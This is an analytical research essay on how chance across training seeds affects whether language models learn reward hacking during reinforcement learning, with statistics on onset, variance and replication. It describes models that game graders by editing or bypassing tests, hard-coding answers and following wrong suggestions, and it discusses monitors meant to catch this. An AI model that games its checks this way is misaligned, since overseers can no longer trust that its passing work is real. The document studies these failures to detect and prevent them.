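A collapsed model has a gap of zero because it passes neither the visible tests nor the hidden ones. If "hacking" and "honest" were the only labels, seven of the ten runs without the penalty would count as hacking and three as honest, even though those three models didn't fully solve any problems. Jiang and colleagues added the third label because, in another training setting, the model without the penalty stopped solving anything and still counted as honest under the gap criterion.

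Collapse also complicates the estimate of p. Without the penalty, seven of ten runs hacked, and all seven were among the eight that could still do the task. The estimated chance that training produces a model that hacks is therefore 70% across all runs, or 88% across runs that produce a working model. A developer would probably notice and discard a collapsed model, so 88% is closer to the risk for a model that might be released.

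Judging a penalty by hacking alone can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harder programming problems with two different penalties, using ten seeds for each. One penalty came from HackTrace, their monitor, which reads the model's internal states as it writes code. The other came from a self-report probe, which reads those states after the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and a fixed reply of "Yes" are appended to the model's answer. At step 360, neither group passed any of the 60 test problems by cheating. But the HackTrace models passed the visible tests honestly in 22% of attempts, compared with 2% for the self-report models, which left the solution file empty in 90% of their attempts.

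The likely reason is that the self-report penalty outweighed the reward for honest work. Passing the tests earned a reward of 1, but between steps 61 and 120 the penalty subtracted an average of 1.99 from honest solutions that passed, so a model could do better by submitting nothing. The HackTrace penalty subtracted 0.05. A version of the self-report probe that Jiang and colleagues retrained on more complete labels did not cause this decline, so the problem was not inherent in the method.

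Collapse can also be temporary. One HackTrace run, seed 11, submitted only empty files at step 120, but by step 240 it passed honestly in 17% of attempts. Seed 15 under the self-report penalty went from 75% empty files at step 120 to 13% at step 240 and 100% at step 360. The label "collapsed" therefore applies to a run only at the step where it was measured, because the run can change within another 120 steps of training.

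### Signs of a split in a published interval

When a paper doesn't give a result for every seed, the interval around the average can still suggest that some runs learned the hack and others didn't. Jiang and colleagues calculate many of their intervals by resampling seeds. For a group of six runs, they draw six at random, with repeats allowed, and average the results. They do this many times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of those averages.

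Some of their groups trained with a weaker self-report penalty on a mix that included problems with wrong visible tests. With the penalty at a tenth of its usual weight, cheating made up 50.9% of passing solutions late in training, with an interval of 17.5% to 83.8% from six seeds. If three of the six runs always cheated and three never did, the average would be 50% and resampling would give an interval of about 17% to 83%, almost the same as the published one.

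Another group, with half that penalty, averaged 40.9% over five seeds, with an interval of 1.3% to 80.4%. Two runs at 100% and three at 0% would give a similar result, with an average of 40% and an interval of 0% to 80%. Five runs with the HackTrace penalty at the same weight averaged 94.8%, with an interval of 87.0% to 99.5%, so all five must have cheated in most of their passing solutions.

A wide interval is only weak evidence that the runs split into some near 0% and others near 100%. Six runs spread evenly between 0% and 100% would give an interval of roughly 23% to 77%, not much narrower than the interval from three runs at 0% and three at 100%.

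### Attempted and successful hacks

Whether a training run counts as having learned a hack depends on whether failed hacks count, as it does for published hacking rates. Jiang and colleagues label attempted and successful hacks separately. An attempted hack is any solution that tampers with the tests, hard-codes answers, treats the visible inputs as special cases or bypasses the evaluation. It counts as successful only if it also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones.

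Counting only successful hacks can give a much lower rate than counting all hacks. To collect examples, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". When it could edit the tests, 16.3% of its 15,200 test attempts contained a hack, but only 2.2% contained a successful one. When it could not edit them, the figures were 21.6% and 17.0%. With a cut-off of 10%, this model would count as hacking in both settings if unsuccessful hacks were included, but only in the second if success were required.

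Papers also disagree about whether to count an answer that solves the problem but cheats anyway. Deng and colleagues, who used the same run_tests() loophole as *Steering RL Training*, count a correct answer as a hack if it also contains a harmful run_tests(), such as one that accepts a program that always returns 0. *Steering RL Training* does not count these answers as hacks. Including them would raise its hacking rate from 79% to as much as 93%.

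Whether hacking comes before or after honest problem-solving in a run can depend on whether one counts all attempted hacks or only successful ones. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them rewrite the test function. In roughly the first ten steps, many answers rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed because the models wrote real tests that their own solutions couldn't pass. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. They then returned to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with print statements that could never fail, and this soon dominated training. Wu and Tang saw the same three phases in all five seeds of both models.

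Under a single-step criterion that counts attempts, these runs could count as hacking before training had taught the models anything, whereas a criterion that counts only successes would put the start after about step 25. Wu and Tang also tried an easier set of problems, on which Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never reached the third phase. The easier problems prevented hacking from emerging if only successful hacks count, but they might not have if early attempts count too.

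### Late, gradual and temporary hacking

A single-step criterion can also be met by chance. Suppose a model's true hacking rate stays below the cut-off, but random variation gives the measured rate a 1% chance of reaching it at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. Requiring three steps in a row cuts this to about 0.02%. False alarms are most likely when the cut-off is low or each step has few attempts. They are also likely when the criterion compares hacks with correct answers on problems the model almost never solves, since a handful of hacks may then be enough.

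Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this noise by averaging over five steps. They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of open-ended tasks, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions). Another language model scored the answers, and they added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise of the answer itself. They counted hacking as having begun when the bonus had raised the average score by a set amount and the feature also appeared in a set share of the highest-scoring answers.

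Instead of choosing one pair of cut-offs, they tried 12. This table shows the most common onset for each run that hacked, and the earliest and latest:

| Tasks and rewarded feature | Most common onset (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, reassuring tone | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 |
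| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

The choice of cut-offs moved the onset by 14 steps or fewer in four of the six runs, but by 142 steps for the three-part format, because this hack grew gradually. Wang and colleagues suggest that the format was harder for the model to produce. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B got it right in 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A range describes the onset of such a slow-growing hack better than a single step.

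The table also shows that whether a run counts as hacking can depend on how long it trains. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at step 400, neither self-praise run would have counted. Two other runs, one on each set of tasks, never hacked. Wang and colleagues think these models might have needed many more steps to discover the rewarded feature. Such runs show only that the hack did not emerge within the steps trained.

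Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset for runs that never reach the 50% cut-off, so a run that never hacked looks the same as one that began hacking at the very end. Their simulator, SimHack, predicts when hacking will begin under a new training recipe. On eight recipes, its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. For one recipe, with a lower learning rate, the error was zero. It was also zero when they predicted the onset in five real runs of that recipe from five others. The most likely explanation is that few or none of the ten runs reached the cut-off, so nearly all of them were assigned the same last step. The average error on the other seven recipes is 12.9%. Reporting how many runs never reached the cut-off, alongside the median onset of those that did, would distinguish runs that never hacked from runs that began late.

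Some runs learn a hack and later lose it, so they meet a single-step criterion but not one based on the final rate. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reports one such run of the model Olmo-32B. Jiang and colleagues' runs with a weak HackTrace penalty followed a similar course. Cheating made up 30% of passing solutions over steps 20 to 120 and 7% at step 120. By steps 260 to 360 it had fallen to zero, although only six of the original 16 seeds contributed to that figure.

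The right criterion for a run like this depends on how it will be used. A developer that plans to release the final model needs the final hacking rate. Someone studying whether a training setup exposes models to a loophole would want to count every run that ever learned to use it. Golechha and colleagues wanted to know how hacking affects a model's other behavior, so for most of their results they chose a checkpoint by hand, right after hacking peaked. That is a sensible way to find models that hack, but the hacking rate at such a checkpoint will usually be higher than at the end of the run.

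## How chance enters a training run

Two runs of the same procedure can end differently because each run learns from its own samples. Each update depends on the answers the model happened to write, and the updated model writes the next batch, so a random difference at one step carries over into later steps.

A model learns a hack in two stages, discovery and amplification. In discovery, the model must produce the hack at least once during training, because the software can only reinforce answers that the grader has scored. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* states more generally that exploration determines which behaviors the reward function evaluates. In amplification, reward makes the hack more common until it dominates or something stops it. Chance can determine whether the model discovers the hack, how fast the hack then spreads, and whether it overtakes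 honest solutions.

### Sources of randomness

Most of the randomness comes from sampling. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. One different token early in an answer can lead to a different program, so 16 attempts at the same problem may include 15 failures and one success.

The order of the training problems also affects whether a model learns to hack. If a run starts with problems the model can't solve, a hack may be the only thing that earns a reward, whereas starting with easier problems may let the model get good at honest solutions first.

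Many experiments train with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Usually, half of the adapter's matrices start at zero and the rest at random values. Two runs with different random values therefore behave identically before training, but the first update changes them differently even if they train on the same data.

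Finally, large training systems spread the work over many machines, and timing can affect the result. Golechha and colleagues used asynchronous training, in which the model generates its next answers with weights that are one update old. In some asynchronous systems, the order in which episodes finish determines which ones go into an update. Processors can also add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding and occasionally a token. A seed normally fixes the problem order, the adapter's initial weights and the random draws, but not these timing effects, so two runs with the same seed can diverge.

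### The chance of discovery

Let q be the probability that an episode contains the hack. If q is constant and episodes are independent, a run of n episodes contains nq hacks on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 256 episodes per step, as in the experiments of Wong and colleagues, a run of 200 steps has 51,200 episodes:

| Probability of a hack per episode (q) | Expected hacks | Chance of at least one |
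|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 46 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.1 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5% |

*Steering RL Training* measured the 0.09% hacking rate before training. At that rate, discovery is nearly certain, and the first hack would appear after four or five steps on average. The models in that experiment took 80 to 100 steps to learn the loophole, so most of the delay probably came after discovery. But the 0.09% includes failed attempts, which earn no reward, so the first rewarded hack may have come later.

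If a hack has a probability of one in a million, about 19 out of 20 repeats of the training run would never produce it, and even careful examination of those runs would not reveal it.

Treating q as constant is a simplification. Training changes the probability of a hack from the first step, even before the grader has rewarded one. A model that gets better at honest solutions may try fewer alternatives. But if training rewards it for writing its own tests, it may become more likely to write fake tests. The probability also varies between problems, so an average of 0.09% could mean that the model hacks often on a few problems and never on the rest.

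Measuring q for a rare hack is also difficult. A developer who samples 10,000 answers before training and finds no hacks can be 95% confident only that q is below about 0.03%. This result doesn't show whether q is close to 0.03%, which would produce about 15 hacks in a run of 51,200 episodes, or one in a million, which would probably produce none.

The research group EleutherAI tried to get around this with importance sampling, which draws answers from a source where hacks are more common and corrects for how much more common they are. The researchers got these answers by fine-tuning a copy of the model on exploits and giving the original model the beginnings of the copy's reasoning. Early in training, the method still underestimated the absolute rate of exploits by orders of magnitude.

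### What one rewarded hack does

Once the model has produced a successful hack, the size of the update depends on how the other attempts at the same problem did. In GRPO, the software calculates an "advantage" for each episode, a number that determines how strongly the update pushes the model toward or away from that answer. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the standard formula:

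advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of 16 attempts earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The group mean is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), or about 0.242. The rewarded attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about +3.9. Each of the others has an advantage of (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about −0.26. The 16 advantages sum to zero.

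The advantage shrinks as successes become more common. If k of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((16 − k)/k):

| Successes in the group | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 16 | +3.9 | −0.26 |
| 4 of 16 | +1.7 | −0.58 |
| 9 of 16 | +0.88 | −1.1 |
| 15 of 16 | +0.26 | −3.9 |
| 16 of 16 | 0 | – |

A hack that is the only success in its group gets an advantage of 3.9. If the group also has eight honest solutions, the hack and each honest solution get 0.88. If every other attempt succeeds, the hack gets an advantage of zero. Hard problems therefore help hacks spread. This fits the results of Wong and colleagues, who found that more runs hacked on their hard problems than on their easier ones. Golechha and colleagues also saw more consistent hacking after they switched to harder problems, filtered so that Claude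 Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%.

A rare hack may not become common even if it receives a large advantage. Suppose the model first produces a one-in-a-million hack at step 100, and the update makes it ten times as likely. Its probability is then one in 100,000, and the chance that it appears again in the remaining 100 steps is only about 23%.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows the same competition between an intended task and a shortcut. The company trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to write short texts that followed several rules, such as having exactly five sentences. It also rewarded the model for using the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. The total reward was a weighted average of the reward for following the rules and the reward for using "silver".

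When the model had to follow every rule to earn any of the visible reward, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half of its answers after 38 steps. Reaching that level took 47 steps with only the easiest rule, which the model followed from the start. It took 77 steps with seven rules and partial credit, which let the model keep improving at the intended task. Adding a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, also encouraged the hack, because the rule made the visible reward harder to earn. Prime Intellect concludes that hacking takes over when the model has little to learn from the intended task because it is either too easy or too hard.

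### When a hack and an honest solution earn the same reward

Chance can also make runs diverge when the hack is already common. In a simplified model of the kind Soubki and colleagues use, a problem has three possible answers: a hack, an honest solution and a failure. Each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, each update changes an answer's score by the learning rate times the total advantage of the episodes with that answer, divided by the group size.

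Suppose the probabilities are 25% for the hack, 25% for the honest solution and 50% for failure. Two repeats of the run each draw a group of 16, and in each group eight attempts succeed, so every success has an advantage of +1. In the first repeat, six of the successes are hacks and two are honest. In the second, two are hacks and six are honest. With a learning rate of 1, chosen to make the effect easy to see, the update gives:

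| | Hack | Honest solution | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| First repeat | 38% | 30% | 32% |
| Second repeat | 30% | 38% | 32% |

The grader scored hacks and honest solutions the same, but the runs now differ in which they produce more often. A split at least as uneven as six to two would occur in 29% of such groups. The lead also tends to grow, because the more common answer is likely to appear more in the next group and so receive more of the total reinforcement. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics*, which analyzes how a model's starting point affects what training amplifies, calls such growth "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

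Real training is less sensitive to chance than this example. Learning rates are much lower, each step averages over many groups, and a language model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update from one problem affects its answers to others. But the example shows why chance can affect which of two nearly tied strategies a model learns, even when discovery is certain.

### The Price equation

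Soubki and colleagues describe amplification with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 as an account of how natural selection shifts a population's average for some trait. In their version, the population consists of the model's possible answers, and a trait is any property that one can score. Let s be an answer's trait score and T the average score over all the model's answers. Let ω be the answer's relative reinforcement, meaning its probability after an update divided by its probability before. If each answer keeps the same score, the change in the average is

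ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between the trait and relative reinforcement. A trait becomes more common if the answers that have it gain probability, whether or not the reward targets it. The full equation has a second term for traits whose score can change for the same answer, such as activity inside the model. That term is zero here because whether a given answer is a hack doesn't change.

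For hacking, s is 1 for a hack and 0 for anything else, so T is the hacking rate. The covariance then simplifies to T × (ω_hack − 1), where ω_hack is the average relative reinforcement of hacks. If an update makes hacks 1.5 times as likely, a hacking rate of 0.1% rises to 0.15%, and a rate of 20% rises to 30%. The relative reinforcement is the same in both cases, but the second increase is 200 times as large in percentage points. If no answer is a hack, the hacking rate can't rise.

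Chance enters through ω, because the update depends on which answers the model sampled. At a hacking rate of 0.09%, about 79% of steps with 256 episodes would contain no hack, so those steps would not directly reinforce hacking. Two repeats of a training run can therefore have the same hacking rate but different values of ω at the next step. The equation is exact for each repeat, but it doesn't give the probability of either outcome. Calculating ω also requires the updated model, and Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a method of accounting, not forecasting.

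The equation was tested in three settings. The first was a simulated model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the answer, and the trait was correlated with that quality but had no effect on the reward. Averaged over five seeds, the trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, as the equation predicted.

The second test measured sycophancy in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The researchers gave it multiple-choice arithmetic problems with a suggested answer and rewarded only correct answers. After training with suggestions that were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion. When suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong ones had almost no effect by the end of training. The Price estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change in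 every condition, averaged over three seeds. The third test tracked 15 internal features of a model with about two billion parameters during 20 steps of training on word problems. Over three seeds, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.98.

Soubki and colleagues plot the individual seeds in the language model experiments to check the equation, but they don't study how the runs differ. Their sycophancy average is close to 100%, though, so all three seeds must have ended up nearly the same.

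On December 3, 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more common. The aim is to find the root cause of misaligned behavior and fix it there. Apollo Research, with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. Such a test can show that the framework applies widely, but measuring how often repeats of one pipeline end differently requires running the same pipeline with new seeds.

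### How starting frequency affects onset

If reward multiplies a hack's odds by the same factor at every step, a rarer hack takes longer to spread but gets there eventually. Prime Intellect tested this by asking Llama-3.2-1B for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarding one word per run:

| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half of answers used it |
|---|---|---|
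| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The results for "forgotten" and "midnight" both fit odds that grow by about 25% per step. At that pace, "ocean" and "copper" would have needed about 25 steps and "Tuesday" about 28, but these rare words took much longer. Prime Intellect attributes the delay to an early search phase that takes up most of the time when a hack is rare. A few lucky or unlucky samples also matter most during this phase.

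Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor" and that rare hacks take longer to emerge but are still possible. The experiment supports this only for hacks that the model is nearly certain to find. The run sampled 12,800 answers (128 per step for 100 steps), so even "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times at its starting frequency. A word that starts at one in a million answers would have had a 1.3% chance of appearing at all.

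The starting frequencies are also less certain than they look. Each matches a whole number of occurrences in 640 answers, which would be just one for "Tuesday". If Prime Intellect measured them that way, the true frequency of "Tuesday" could be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%. The table has only one run for each word, so it can't show how much the onset would vary between seeds.

The lack of repeats matters even more for Prime Intellect's test of prompts. When the 1B model was told not to write about metals, the hack took off at step 41 instead of step 64, and when it was told that it could optimize for any scoring pattern, the hack took off at step 51. With a 3B model, the hack again took off earlier with the first instruction, at step 53 instead of step 66, but with the second it didn't take off within 100 steps. The second instruction may affect the two models differently, or one of the runs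 may have been unusual.

### Cheating in earlier training data

A model's starting hacking rate depends on its earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a number game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives the problem in one file and the test in another, and it can hack by editing the problem to make it easier or editing the test so that it always passes.

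When the researchers trained eight models on the game with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. For the models that hadn't, they then tried fine-tuning on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began to hack within 100 steps and ended up hacking in over 96% of their answers. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout.

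The share of cheating solutions also affected how early hacking began. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three models started hacking latest with the 5% share. Llama-3.2-3B reached a final hacking rate of around 80% with every share, while the two Qwen models had a lower final rate with 5%.

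Earlier training can also determine which hack a model learns. Qwen2.5-7B was first trained on examples of o4-mini cheating, and it almost always hacked by overriding the test. Qwen2.5-3B learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone and always changed the target number in the problem.

These results favor near-determinism, since a small change in the data had a large effect in the same direction on several models. But Khalifa and colleagues plot only one run per condition, which makes some of their comparisons harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, hardly hacked even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data. They suggest that the model's earlier training may have made it resistant, but this run may also have failed to learn the hack by chance.

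### Do repeated runs agree?

Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AISI repeated some of their training runs when they reproduced an Anthropic study with open models. They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three loopholes, one of which was to exit the program before the tests ran. In one setting, they first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes, then trained each model with two seeds without mentioning the loopholes in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did in either run.

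The two seeds agreed for all four models, which is evidence that the model and the setup mattered more than the seed. If every model had a 50% chance of learning the hack, the seeds would agree for all four only 6% of the time. Chance could still have a smaller effect. If the Olmo models had a 90% chance of learning the hack and the GPT-OSS models a 10% chance, the seeds would agree for all four 45% of the time.

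The difference between the model families also depended on the setup. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with a prompt that described the hacks, all four models learned to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found almost the reverse of the first result in experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks, while GPT-OSS models much more readily picked up a general tendency to hack after fine-tuning on examples. So a model's result in one setting is a poor predictor of its result in another, even if every seed gives the same result.

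In a third setting, Golechha and colleagues described the hacks in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. They varied the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. All four models learned to hack at most of the strengths tested, but one Olmo-32B run learned the hack and later stopped using it. That strength was run with only one seed, so it isn't clear whether the penalty or chance was responsible. In some longer runs, the reward fell to nearly zero and the model later learned to hack again, which the researchers could not explain.

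In other experiments, all five seeds gave the same result for each of Wu and Tang's two models, while results varied among the ten seeds that Jiang and colleagues trained without a penalty. Wong and colleagues saw both patterns with the same model and loophole by changing only the problems. Seeds should tend to give the same result when the conditions strongly favor or strongly discourage a hack, and different results when the conditions are more evenly balanced. Agreement among a few seeds in one setting therefore doesn't show that chance is unimportant in others.

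### Chance at frontier scale

Chance probably matters much less in the training of the largest models. These experiments used models with between half a billion and 120 billion parameters, and most runs were short. If a frontier run had 100 million episodes, a one-in-a-million hack would appear about 100 times. The hack would almost certainly appear at least once, compared with a 5% chance in a small run. A hack as common as the one in *Steering RL Training* would appear about 90,000 times.

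Larger batches also make amplification more predictable. If 0.1% of episodes are hacks, a step with 256 episodes contains 0.26 hacks on average, give or take about 0.5, which is twice the average. A step with 100,000 episodes contains 100 hacks on average, give or take about 10. With the larger batch, two repeats of a run would have nearly the same updates and be more likely to follow the same path.

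Models that already know about hacks discover them even more easily. In the AISI experiment, the synthetic documents raised the hacking rate without hints from zero to only slightly above zero, but this was enough for the Olmo models to discover hacks during training once the researchers had increased the group size and changed another setting to encourage exploration. A frontier model that has read many descriptions of reward hacking may start with a much higher q than a small model. If so, frontier models will find and exploit a common loophole in their training environment in practically every run, and developers should fix the loophole instead of hoping for a lucky seed.

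This argument is convincing for discovery but weaker for amplification, because a model that finds a hack may not adopt it. The runs of Wong and colleagues lasted 400 steps, or 102,400 episodes, twice as many as in the table of expected hacks above. If the starting rate of 0.09% had also applied to their easier problems and stayed constant, each run would have contained about 92 hacks or attempts, yet four of ten runs didn't learn to hack. More training might have changed that, or it might have made the honest solutions so reliable that the hack no longer had any advantage.

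Competition between strategies could also matter at frontier scale. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to study when training favors reasoning about how to get reward over other behavior that also scores well. In that model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still win if the training tasks are more diverse, and a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot separates the cases where it wins from those where it loses. Repeated runs should agree unless they are close to such a boundary, where small random differences could decide the outcome. Large batches would narrow the range of conditions where this happens.

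Longer training runs also don't eliminate rare hacks, because they only change which hacks count as rare. With 100 million episodes, a hack with a probability of one in a billion per episode has about a 10% chance of appearing. Suppose there are 100 different hacks this rare, and the model learns every one that appears. Almost every run would produce a model with at least one hack, and the average would be about ten, but two runs would share only about one. A developer who fixed all the loopholes found in the first run could then retrain and get a model with nine or ten new hacks.

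## What the hacking rate of one trained model can and cannot show

A hacking rate measured on one trained model describes that model. The argument against using it to judge the training procedure has three premises:

1. Repeats of a training procedure can produce models with different hacking rates.
2. Testing a model measures the hacking rate of that model only.
3. One rate gives no information about how much rates differ between runs.

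If all three are true, no amount of testing on one model can reveal how often the procedure produces a model that hacks.

The first premise matters more for some kinds of training than for others. The ten runs that Jiang and colleagues trained without a penalty ended very differently, but their main hack detector performed almost identically when they retrained it with four new seeds. Its accuracy score averaged 0.987 over the five seeds, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the standard deviation rounded to zero. The researchers had to train the detector five times to learn that one run would have been enough.

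### A two-level model

Suppose a laboratory repeated its training procedure many times. The hacking rate would vary by chance from run to run. Let θ_j be the hacking rate of run j, meaning the probability that an episode from that run is a hack, on a stated set of tasks and prompts. Let μ be the mean of θ_j over all possible runs, and let B be the variance of θ_j over those runs, called the between-run variance.

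Testers never see θ_j itself. They see the share of hacks in n episodes, which differs from θ_j by a sampling error. If the episodes are independent, this error has a variance of θ_j(1 − θ_j)/n. Let W, the within-run variance, be the average of θ_j(1 − θ_j) over all possible runs. The observed rate of a randomly chosen run then has a variance of B + W/n. Averaging over J independent runs divides this by J:

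variance of the mean = B/J + W/(Jn)

Adding episodes to each run shrinks only the second term, while adding runs shrinks both.

With a single run, the variance is B + W/n, which approaches B as n grows but never falls below it. The tester also can't estimate B, the variance between runs. The usual method is to add up the squared differences between each run's rate and the average, divide by J − 1, where J is the number of runs, and then make a small correction for sampling error. With one run, the only difference is zero and so is the divisor, so the formula gives 0/0. Sellam and colleagues note that their 25 copies of BERT allow an estimate of the variance due to the seed, which a single copy would not.

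The standard margin of error for a percentage includes only the within-run term, so it shrinks as episodes are added, however large B is.

Medical trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment can have the same problem. Keller, Deemer and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake*, criticized a trial of exercise programs at four college campuses in China. The 102 women in the trial followed a low-, medium- or high-intensity program or none, but each campus had only one of the four. The average change in body fat was 3.9 percentage points in the high-intensity group and 1.0 in the control group. The exercise or a difference between the campuses could have caused this gap, and the trial's data cannot separate the two. Keller and colleagues got the same figures when they reran the analysis, because the statistical method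 produces an answer whether or not the design supports one.

In *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023) criticized a trial with 41 patients in each of two hospitals, one hospital per treatment. Adding patients would not have helped, because the degrees of freedom for testing the treatment equal the number of hospitals minus two, which is zero. In a study of reward hacking, the training run corresponds to the hospital and the episodes to its patients. Statisticians use the term pseudo-replication for treating many measurements of one unit as if they came from many independent units.

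### When each run either learns the hack or doesn't

The model becomes simpler if runs have only two outcomes. Suppose a run learns the hack with probability p and then hacks at rate h. Otherwise it hacks at a low residual rate, r. The average over all possible runs is

μ = p × h + (1 − p) × r

and the between-run variance is

B = p(1 − p)(h − r)²

B is zero if p is 0% or 100%, because every run then has the same outcome. For given values of h and r, B is largest when p is 50%.

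A measured rate of 20% in one model is compatible with very different values of these quantities:

| Chance that a run learns the hack (p) | Average rate in runs that learn it (h) | Rate in other runs (r) | Average over all runs (μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | – | 20% |
| 5% | 20% | 0% | 1% |
| 100% | 60%, varying widely | – | 60% |
| 10% | 100% | 20% | 28% |

In the second row, the laboratory happened to get one of the rare runs that hack. In the third, every run learns the hack, but the tested model uses it unusually little. In the last row, the tested model never learned the main hack, and its 20% is the residual rate, perhaps from a simpler trick it already knew before training. One in ten repeats of that procedure would produce a model that hacks in every episode.

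### The interval from a single run

Suppose a tester finds that one model hacks in 200 of 1,000 episodes. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval for this model's rate is 20% plus or minus 2.5 points. Four times as many episodes would halve the margin.

Suppose also that a hacking rate of 20% meets the stated criterion for having learned the hack. The 1,000 episodes then provide only one observation for estimating p, in which one run out of one learned the hack. The probability of that result is p. An exact 95% interval excludes a value of p only if it would make a result this high, or this low, less than 2.5% likely. Here that excludes only values below 2.5%, so the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%, and even a million episodes would not change it. If the run had not learned the hack, the interval would have been 0% to 97.5%.

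Repeating the training narrows the interval, but slowly. Seven of the ten runs without a penalty hacked, which gives an interval of 35% to 93% for how often such training produces a model that hacks.

A Bayesian analysis combines the observation with what the tester already believed about p. If every value of p seemed equally likely before the run, one hacking run gives a 95% interval of 16% to 99%, which is still very wide. Better prior evidence would narrow it. A high p would be a reasonable guess, for example, if the model already hacked occasionally before training, the run was long and the honest solution was out of reach. But that conclusion would come mostly from knowledge of how training works and from other experiments, and very little from the 1,000 test episodes.

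A single hacking run proves that the procedure can produce a model that hacks. A developer who sees how the hack works can close the loophole without knowing p. A single clean run doesn't rule out hacking in other runs of the same procedure, and it may have several explanations. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests a method for preventing reward hacking in a small simulated environment, mostly with one seed per setting. None of the runs that used a learned approval signal hacked, which could be due to the method, too little training, or luck. These runs lasted 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and the agent may have been too poor at the task to hack. The paper lists the lack of averages over several seeds as an important gap.

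### How many independent episodes a set of runs is worth

When there are several runs, the intraclass correlation measures how alike the episodes of one run are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between runs:

intraclass correlation = B / (B + W)

It is 0 if all runs have the same hacking rate, as in case A from the beginning, and 1 if each run either always hacks or never does, as in case B.

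The correlation determines how much information repeated episodes add. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the standard formula for the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average. With n episodes per run, it is

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × intraclass correlation

Dividing the total number of episodes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of episodes, each from a different training run, that would estimate the average equally precisely. It equals the total number of episodes when the correlation is 0 and falls to the number of runs when the correlation is 1. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* similarly points out that if all the patients at a practice were identical, there would be no advantage in measuring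 more than one.

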